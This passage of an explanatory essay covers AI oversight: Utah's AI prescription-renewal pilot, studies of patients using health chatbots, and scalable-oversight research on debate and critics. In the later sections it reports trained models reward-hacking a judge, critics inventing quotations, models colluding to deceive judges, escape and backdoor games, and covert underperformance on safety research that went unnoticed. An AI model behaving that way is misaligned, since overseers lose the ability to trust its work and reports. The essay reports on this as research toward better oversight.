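The AI office's memorandum, written two weeks later, contains a better defence of those phases. It compares the AI with the care patients get now, which often doesn't include a careful assessment. Covering doctors work through queues of renewal requests with limited review, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Some patients stop taking their medicine. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are associated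 with not taking medicines as prescribed. Easier renewals could prevent only some of these deaths, since people also stop because of cost or side effects.

The board's argument is therefore strongest for patients whose own doctors would have examined them at renewal, and the state's is strongest for patients who would have run out of pills. The pilot's overall effect on health depends on which kind of patient uses it. The state could compare hospital admissions and missed doses among Doctronic's users with those among similar patients who renew in the usual way. But the AI office had no robust evidence of benefit after three months and plans to measure most outcomes only in later phases, so Utah may reduce physician review before it knows whether the service improves health.

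The board has since gained some influence. It has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office, and new proposals for clinical pilots go to that group before approval.

In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, raised the concern that once people have accepted an AI system, its developer may be able to change it substantially without the scrutiny it first received. Pavelle already hopes to add injectable drugs to the list if the system proves safe. The requirement of 250 reviews for each medication group would provide some protection if the state treated new kinds of drugs as new groups.

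### A physician's name on the prescription

Every renewal carries a physician's name, including those that no physician has read. According to the state's FAQ, the physician approves each renewal either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI. In the later phases, the physician would be responsible for the protocol, much as the paediatricians who approve a treatment chart for nurses are responsible for the chart.

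The FAQ presents the reviewing physician as accountable for every order and describes the licensing standards for such professionals as unchanged. However, in the signed agreement, the Division promises not to enforce those standards against someone who is only the named prescriber. None of the changes to the agreement listed in the FAQ affects this promise. The promise probably does not protect the physician in phase 1, since she is more than the named prescriber. It would start to matter in phase 2, when renewals go out before she has read them.

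The physician's name on a renewal is still useful because the pharmacist knows whom to contact and an injured patient may have someone to sue. The possibility of a lawsuit also gives the physician a reason to insist on a cautious protocol. But she cannot stop a particular bad renewal if she never sees the case.

### Malpractice insurance

Mello's commentary also criticises the agreement for leaving Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. She told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not settled whether the company behind an AI has the responsibility a prescribing doctor normally has, mostly because nobody has asked them to decide the question.

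Doctronic says that it has a malpractice policy covering its AI and that the policy is the first of its kind. The state's FAQ requires companies in the pilots to carry such insurance or to insure themselves, in which case claims are covered only up to what the company can pay. But the agreement that Doctronic signed does not mention insurance.

Insurance also does little for a patient who has signed away her claim. In May 2026 the AI office found that Doctronic's terms of service denied all liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The FAQ now states that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

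Such a limit on liability would also give the company less reason to prevent errors. Suppose a physician's review costs $10. If an error costs Doctronic at most $200, reviews pay for themselves only if they prevent at least one error in every 20 renewals. If an error costs $100,000, preventing one in every 10,000 renewals is enough. Full liability could persuade a company to keep more review than the state requires, and an insurer might demand the extra review as a condition of coverage. This works only if injured patients make claims, and a patient whose kidneys slowly fail may never connect the damage with a renewal.

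### The pharmacist's check

Once physicians stop reviewing renewals in advance, the pharmacist is the only health professional who handles every renewal before the patient takes the drug. Doctronic must label the renewals as coming from an AI, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician.

A pharmacist has much of the knowledge an overseer needs. She can recognise a dangerous dose, or a clash with another drug that her pharmacy supplies. But she usually can't see laboratory results or hospital notes, so she would miss many of the errors the AI misses. She may also lack time. Doctronic's proposal describes pharmacists as overburdened, and the state designed the pilots to change their work as little as possible.

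From phase 2, Doctronic has to report how often pharmacists refer renewals to its physicians. A low rate could mean that the AI makes few errors or that pharmacists seldom look for them. To find out which, the state could send participating pharmacies test renewals with planted errors, count how many the pharmacists query, and cancel them all before any patient receives the drug.

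## Patients who use a chatbot with no clinician present

In Utah, a pharmacist handles a prescription renewal before the patient takes the drug, even when no physician reads it. A person who asks a chatbot about her symptoms at home, however, is the only overseer of its answer. She has full authority to reject the advice and often has time to think about it. But she usually lacks the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, and even physicians often accepted the errors that researchers planted in AI advice.

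The patient who checks the chatbot's answer is also its main source of information about her illness. If she leaves out a symptom because she doesn't know it matters, she is unlikely to notice that the answer ignores it.

Many people now use chatbots in this way. In a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, 34% used chatbots for health, 25% used them to find the cause of symptoms, and 15% used them to help decide whether to see a doctor (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). OpenAI says over 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health, according to a Chinese news report from July (凤凰网, *OpenAI上线ChatGPT Health*, 2026).

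### The Oxford experiment

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well members of the public do with a chatbot's help. They released the study as a preprint, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, in 2025 and published it in *Nature Medicine* in 2026.

The 1,298 participants lived in Britain, and most had no medical training. Each received a written scenario with a person's symptoms, habits and medical history, and had to work out what was wrong and what to do, such as calling an ambulance or treating the problem at home. The scenarios covered ten conditions. A panel of doctors had decided the right action beforehand, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control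 group that used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine.

The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* (Science News) and *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026).

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
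|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | About 56% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | About 44% |
| People using their usual methods | Over 40% | No worse than with a model |

The models alone identified nearly all the conditions, but people who used them missed about two-thirds. The models alone chose the wrong action about 44% of the time, compared with about 56% for people who used them. Better communication between people and the models would therefore have helped much more with diagnosis than with the decision to seek care, which matters more for a patient's safety.

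The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on AI in medicine at Stanford, told the newspaper that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. Someone in pain can answer questions that a written scenario does not cover, but may be too frightened or tired to read a long reply.

### Two descriptions of the same headache

Two participants received the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested it was a migraine or tension headache and advised resting in a dark room and taking an ordinary painkiller. The other described similar symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that participant to go to an emergency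 room.

The first participant didn't mention that the headache had started suddenly, and GPT-4o didn't ask how it had started, although the answer could have changed its advice. GPT-4o then gave a confident explanation without indicating that anything was missing. A participant who didn't know that sudden onset matters still had no reason to mention it.

The participant was only partly to blame, because the first message contained enough information to justify urgent care. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be a sign of meningitis, which GPT-4o named in the other conversation.

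In another conversation, a participant whose scenario described gallstones reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, but did not say where the pains were or how often they came. The model suggested indigestion. About half of the mistakes appeared to come from users giving too little information, according to The Star. In other cases, the model gave wrong or misleading information, or the participant ignored a correct diagnosis.

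### Why simulated patients did not predict the result

Researchers often test medical chatbots on patients simulated by a second language model. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that real people often left out relevant details and misunderstood or ignored the advice. A simulated patient that gives a full account makes none of these mistakes, and researchers usually score the chatbot's final answer, so nobody has to understand or act on it.

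Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) ran a simulation of this kind with 1,273 medical exam questions in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. The simulated patient described each case accurately over three rounds of conversation. All six models scored within six points of their scores when given the question directly. Because the patient left out nothing important, the simulation could not have revealed a drop in scores like the one in the Oxford study.

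The researchers then had the simulated patient believe a wrong diagnosis and emphasise whatever supported it. Accuracy fell by 7 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 39 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ended at 25%, no better than guessing among four answers. For every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's belief. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match the belief a third of the time, and the fall in accuracy is therefore better evidence that the patient's belief misled the models.

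Instructing the models to look out for bias helped little. When a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the finished conversation and made the diagnosis, accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most models. The original models had also made their diagnoses from the finished conversation, so the gain came from changing the model. Some of it may be because o1-mini was better at exam questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the stronger ones lost the least accuracy, so current models may be less affected by mistaken beliefs.

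### Letting the model ask the questions

Bean argues that chatbots should gather information as doctors do, so that patients don't have to write the perfect question. OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the experiment. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford experiment with models from 2026, but other studies have tested whether newer models ask the right questions.

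In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent vague opening messages to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one message, the patient reported vomiting and suggested that food poisoning might be the cause. The patient was diabetic and had skipped insulin, which can cause ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. Across four cases and three models, nine of the 12 first replies gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines.

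An instruction to ask the most important questions first reduced those nine replies to none, but it did not ensure that the models asked about diabetes. In a harder version, a simulated patient revealed medical facts only when asked, except that it volunteered the skipped insulin at a fixed point. Before that point, diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it. Every model recognised the danger once the patient mentioned the insulin. The study shows that a model can ask several sensible questions and still miss the important one, but it had too few cases, each run only once, to establish how often this happens.

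Evidence from people with real symptoms is more encouraging. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among users who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate at including the right diagnosis in their first five suggestions. Standard questions from medical training and questions the model chose worked about equally well.

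The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, so the benefit of an interview does not depend on the latest technology. However, the researchers scored the chatbot's list and did not measure whether users understood it or what they did next. The Oxford participants lost information at that stage too.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patients can manage a chatbot's medical interview alone. The trial, in western China, randomly assigned 2,069 hospital patients and carers to use a chatbot called PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or to go straight to a specialist. PreA asked about the patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests.

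| | PreA alone | PreA with staff help | No PreA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with the chatbot | 3.51 minutes | 3.48 minutes | None |
| Time with the specialist | 3.14 minutes | 3.17 minutes | 4.41 minutes |

Patients who used PreA alone also found it easier to communicate with the specialist than patients who didn't use it (3.99 compared with 3.44 out of 5). Their results did not differ significantly from those of patients who had help using it. Tao and colleagues conclude that the chatbot can operate autonomously. It could collect a history without staff, and consultations became shorter for patients at every level of education. But patients spent almost the same time with the chatbot whether or not staff helped them, so the staff may not have done much.

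A specialist saw every patient after they used PreA, so the chatbot was not their only source of advice. The main outcomes were time and ratings, which do not measure whether patients would have been safe with the chatbot's conclusions alone. A shorter consultation could weaken oversight, because the specialist has less time to notice something the chatbot missed.

Medical records could supply facts that a patient does not think to mention. Users in the United States have been able to connect their records to ChatGPT since July 2026, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). A record of an insulin prescription might have prompted the missing question in the vomiting case. People who rarely see a doctor depend most on the chatbot, but connecting their records helps them least because those records contain little information.

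### Telling the patient when to seek care

A patient doesn't need a correct diagnosis from a chatbot if it reliably sends her to hospital when she should go. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT Health does this, soon after OpenAI launched it in January 2026. They wrote 60 cases, varied details such as the patient's race and sex, and asked it to choose among four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department at once.

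The 64 responses came from only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, and the asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health made no such error in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke. The 52% error rate therefore shows a weakness with particular emergencies and does not estimate how often ChatGPT Health would miss an emergency in ordinary use.

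The test format also mattered. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the original versions of the same four cases to six other models released by early 2026. The models rated the urgency too low in 17% of responses when they had to answer in the original format, and in 50% when they could reply freely to a message written in a patient's style. All the free replies counted as errors recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24 to 48 hours".

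Sixty percent of the free replies made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or report. This is sensible in a conversation, because the patient may be the only one who can see whether she is getting worse, but it also leaves her to make part of the judgement. A person having an asthma attack may not realise that her breathing meets the chatbot's description of an emergency. An instruction to get urgent care now leaves her less to interpret.

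Firm advice causes problems if the chatbot gives it too often. ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses to cases that people could safely have monitored at home, although it sent none of them to an emergency department. Someone in a city might make an unnecessary appointment, but a family two days' travel from a clinic could spend its savings on the journey and hesitate to follow the next warning, even if it was right.

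### Tests by physicians before release

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) advertises a "physician-informed design". Physicians can find errors that a patient would not recognise, and the developer can correct them for every user at once. But physicians who write test cases tend to include the details that matter, which a patient's first message often omits. Hua and colleagues therefore want tests to begin with the vague and misspelled messages that patients might send.

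Such tests also miss rare errors. Suppose a flaw endangers one user in 100,000. If 300 million people ask a health question each week, the flaw would endanger about 3,000 of them. By the rule of three, physicians would have to read about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

Before each major release, a developer could instead ask ordinary people to use the chatbot and have physicians judge what they decide to do. The Oxford experiment needed only about 1,300 people. A test of that size would miss rare dangers, but it could show whether people understand the advice well enough to make better decisions than they would with a search engine.

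### Whether a chatbot is better than no care

A patient with no doctor to ask may have to choose between a chatbot's imperfect answer and a guess. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that underserved rural communities in the United States send nearly 600,000 health messages a week, and that 70% of health conversations take place outside clinic hours. OpenAI's researchers accept that AI will not reopen a closed hospital, but argue that it can help people interpret information and prepare for care, as quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says*. These figures are evidence of demand, but provide little evidence about whether users' health improves.

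The Oxford control group provides a partial test, because its members had no clinician either. Participants who used chatbots did no better than the control group, but the models were from 2024 and the control group could use search engines. A person who struggles to read medical websites might benefit more from a chatbot that answers her question in simple words.

The benefit also depends on how many users would otherwise have seen a clinician. The formula for waiving expert oversight everywhere applies here too, if the share of patients whom experts can reach is replaced by the share of users who gave up a clinician for the chatbot. Suppose people mishandle 30% of illnesses without care and 10% with a clinician. If people using a chatbot mishandle 15%, it does good overall as long as fewer than 75% of its users gave up a clinician for it. If they mishandle 27%, it does good overall only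 if fewer than 15% did.

Surveys give a rough idea of who these users are in the United States. More than half of recent users consult AI before or after seeing a doctor, according to West Health (2026), so they have not given up a clinician. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 14% of recent users said they could not pay for a doctor's visit and 27% said they did not want to. The argument concerns those who could not pay. Those who did not want to pay might have seen a doctor if the chatbot had not existed, or might have stayed at home anyway, and the survey does not show which.

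A randomised trial could answer the question for a particular place. Researchers could choose villages without a clinic, give half of them phones with free access to a chatbot in the local language, and offer the same to the others a year later. They would need to visit every household, because people who stay at home and die do not appear in clinic records. They should compare deaths, lasting harm and the time seriously ill people took to reach care, and separately count the people who stayed at home because the chatbot reassured them. The trial would have to be large. The AI Consult trial in Kenya enrolled over 9,000 patients and still could not establish whether a moderate benefit was real.

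## Debate and critique: experiments with judges who know less than the model

A patient who consults a chatbot at home has to judge its answer alone. Researchers in scalable oversight have tried to help people in this position by having a second model criticise the answer.

Developers need scalable oversight for training models as well as for using them. They commonly train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, the model learns to sound right.

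### Sandwiching

If a model knew more than everyone, nobody could score a method for overseeing it. In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to test such methods earlier, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the model is better than the participants but worse than a group of experts. The participants use the method to supervise the model without help from the experts, who then score the result. If the participants come close to the experts' level, the method might also work where no expert exists.

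*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, in which participants simply chatted with an unreliable model to answer difficult questions. They did better than the model alone and better than they did without it.

That result may have little to do with good supervision. *Confirmation bias* reanalyses the data and finds that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy helps only while people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

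The same paper reports two new experiments with questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each questioned GPT-3.5 about four questions with two possible answers. The model's answer was right for three of the four. People were right 55% of the time before the conversations and 71% afterwards, less than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers.

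The judges reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the model had got wrong. They therefore corrected 37.5% of its errors, and must have overturned about 18% of its right answers. By the formula for an overseer's net effect, their review would have helped only if the model had been wrong more than 32% of the time. Even the 37.5% overstates how well they caught errors, because in 20 of those 72 conversations the model itself argued for the right answer.

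Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both answers. These participants were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

The second experiment gave people more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also had a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. People with the list averaged 73%, compared with 74% for those without it and 75% for GPT-4. After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

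### How a debate works

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested a version in which two debaters have read a short story and the judge has not. In an invented example that follows their rules, the question is why a pilot called Mara lands on a moon. One debater must argue that her ship is short of fuel, and the other must argue for the right answer, that she is looking for her brother.

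1. The judge reads the question and the two answers. She has nothing to go on, so she gives each a probability of 50%.
2. Both debaters write an opening statement without seeing the other's. The first quotes Mara telling her crew that they are nearly out of fuel. The second quotes a passage in which she finds her brother's name in an old landing record. Software marks both quotations as genuine.
3. The judge finds the first quotation more direct and raises the probability of the fuel answer to 65%. She asks the second debater to explain it.
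4. The first debater dismisses the landing record as background. The second quotes the story's next sentence, in which the narrator reveals that Mara is lying and the tank is full.
5. The judge moves to 90% for the brother. She can stop there or pay a small penalty for another round, which would give the first debater a chance to reply.

The first debater's quotation was real but misleading. The judge could not have known that the next sentence mattered, but the opponent had read it and had a reason to show it to her.

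The judge's score gives her a reason to report her true beliefs. If she continues the debate *t* times and finishes by giving the right answer a probability *p*, her score is

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*

The judge loses 0.15 points if her final probability for the right answer is 90%, 1 point if it is 50%, and 3.3 points if it is 10%, so she loses the most when she is confident in a wrong answer. Another round is worthwhile only if she expects what she learns from it to gain her more than 0.05 points.

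Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In the standard version, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A consultant who had to defend the fuel answer would quote Mara's words and stop. Unless the judge happened to ask for the next sentence, the judge wouldn't learn that Mara was lying.

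### Refuting a lie and hiding one

Debate should favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater defending a false answer has to keep a whole account consistent, while the opponent needs to find just one flaw. The judge then has to check only that flaw.

People don't seem to resist falsehoods very well when no one argues the other side. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which a language model tried to persuade people. When people were unsure, the model persuaded them of false claims as easily as true ones. It was less persuasive with false claims only when people were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped the model. No one argued against the persuader in these conversations, so the results support adding an opponent. They also suggest that the truth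 may have less of an advantage as models become more persuasive.

The main objection, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, is that a long argument can contain an error that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The opponent may know that the answer is false, perhaps from solving the problem another way, but be unable to find the bad step. An opponent who challenges a step at random has one chance in 1,000 of picking the wrong one. Insisting that there is an error somewhere doesn't help, because an opponent could say the same about a correct argument of that length. The debater may not know where the error is either, in which case questions won't expose it.

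In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a theoretical reply called prover-estimator debate. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The second model can then express doubt without knowing which step is wrong. Michael and colleagues reply more modestly that a judge who cannot follow either side can report that she is unsure. That would prevent a confident mistake but leave the question unanswered.

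Experiments with human judges have hardly tested this objection. The debates ran to about 1,000 words or fewer, and the debaters could usually settle the question with a quotation or a fact.

### The first positive results

Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debating team. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions about the same kind of stories. This table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

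| Debaters or consultants | Judges | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

GPT-4 was a poor debater in the 2023 experiment. It often repeated quotations, and judges could more easily catch it arguing for the wrong answer than trust it when it argued for the right one. Skilled human consultants, by contrast, deceived the judges in 40% of the cases where they had to argue for the wrong answer.

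Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. This is encouraging for debate, since models are likely to become more persuasive. But the experiment depended on software that verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without it, a debater could have invented a different story to support the wrong answer.

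The mistakes also had different causes. In 52% of the consultancies between people that the judge got wrong, the judge never got the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater failed to use important evidence that a better debater might have used.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added mathematics, coding and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to argue for. But when the judge could see the whole problem, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer alone.

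### When a debate should overrule the model

Consultancy is easy to beat when the model is assigned a side at random. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it rates as most likely, and that answer is usually right. A clinic would want to know whether a debate improves on accepting the model's answer.

If a judge is right in 84% of debates, whether or not the model's original answer was correct, she corrects 84% of its errors and overturns 16% of its right answers. Her review therefore helps only if the model is wrong more than 16% of the time. For a model that errs 5% of the time, the debates would roughly triple the error rate, to 16%.

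A judge can do better by overruling the model only when she is confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right about 94% of those. A judge who overruled the model only at that confidence level would correct about 61% of its errors and overturn about 4% of its right answers, so her review would help if the model was wrong more than 6% of the time.

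This depends on judges knowing when they are likely to be right. The judges in Khan's experiment were, if anything, too cautious. In Michael and colleagues' debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

### People who start with the wrong belief

The judges in these story debates had no opinions beforehand, but overseers often do. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after a consultancy. Among people who began with mainstream beliefs, consultancy reduced accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

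*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that used a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The 507 human participants considered little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person chose between two specific statements, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. In a debate, each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

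People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancies. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is only 7.6 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that only about 92 people were in the debate group and about 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. The debate group also had more room to improve, because it started about ten points lower.

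Combining several people's verdicts worked better. When the researchers weighted votes by how confident each person was, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Discussion among the judges after a debate had no measurable benefit.

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges that were all weaker than the debater. The table includes most of the models they tested without first giving them a belief.

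| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the AI judges in the table, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small model, became significantly worse, so the paper's title is a little too sweeping. Two other models also improved significantly when the researchers instructed them to start from a general belief, true or false.

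Carro and colleagues suggest that most of the AI judges gained little because they already knew the facts. This explanation fits Khan's earlier experiment, where the AI judges had not read the stories and gained a great deal. It doesn't explain why Gemma got worse. Gemma may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

When a judging panel of three copies of one AI model discussed a debate, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time but a wrong one only 18% of the time. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. A clinic using several models to check another would therefore probably do better with models from different developers than with copies of one.

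### Critics that help a weaker judge

Critiques may help a judge even without a full debate. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a language model helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code in 2024. In both studies, the critic sometimes described problems that did not exist. The 2022 study also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so better critics may not be enough to oversee better models.

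*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the solution was right. The solver presented its own answer instead of arguing for a randomly assigned side, which made consultancy a fairer comparison.

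Debate improved the judges' verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The gains were 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's view without checking it. One of those judges checked the problem for itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

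Before relying on a critic, an employer could test whether the critic beats the judge working alone and whether the judge investigates the critic's objections. This would require some problems with known answers.

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds added nothing measurable. This matters for busy overseers because a short critique would take a few seconds to read, while a 600-word debate like those in Carro's experiment takes two and a half minutes at 240 words a minute. That is about a quarter of the time that some Kenyan clinical officers have for each patient.

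### Training with a critic

The verdicts in Elasky's experiment could serve as rewards for training a model, but the experiment did not include any training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for solutions that a weaker model, acting as judge, accepted. The researchers had the right answers and used them to measure progress, but did not give them to the judge.

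Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, a failure researchers call reward hacking. By the 30% mark in training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and by the 60% mark almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The researchers then trained the model to play both solver and critic. If the judge's votes gave the solver a reward of *r*, the critic received 1 − *r*, so each could gain only at the other's expense. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the right answers. With the critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak instead of falling. This stability probably matters more than the small gain in peak accuracy, because a developer with no answer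 key would not know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early tests without a word limit, it wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but also ruled out detailed explanations. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and errors, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply recovered most of the lost accuracy. A reply may therefore be more useful against a critic that has learned to mislead the judge than against the untrained critics in Elasky's experiment.

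Weak judges might also do better if the models cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreements step by step instead of trying to win. With the weakest AI judge, this beat debate by an average of 6.3%, but with two stronger judges it did slightly worse than debate. The danger is that two models that share a mistaken belief would have no disagreement to resolve.

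### Wider gaps between overseer and model

Oversight generally becomes less likely to succeed as the model pulls further ahead of its overseer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by having language models play four games in which one side tries to evade the other's oversight. They gave each side an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. If the overseer's rating in a game is *G* and the other side's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

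1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the two sides have equal ratings, 24% if the other side is rated 200 points higher, and 9% if it is rated 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues estimated separately for each game how a model's general ability relates to its skill at that game, because one does not translate directly into the other. They then predicted how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

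| Game | The overseer's task | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate ranks highest partly because a judge guessing at random is right half the time, so 51.7% is almost no better than guessing. More encouragingly, on the main set of questions, more capable judges chose the right answer more often, and more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. But Engels and colleagues assumed that the debaters would oppose each other, and two advanced models might instead work together to deceive the judge.

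These predictions allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every check must succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances for each check. If the model is 400 points ahead of the overseer and neither side has an advantage in the game, a single check succeeds 9% of the time, but two checks across gaps of 200 points both succeed only 6% of the time (0.24²). If the game gives the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, a single check succeeds 50% of the time and two in a row succeed 58% of the time. A chain therefore helps only where checking is already easier than evading the check.

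AI companies also use models to monitor other models. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model did worse work on safety research without saying so.

### One person questioning one model

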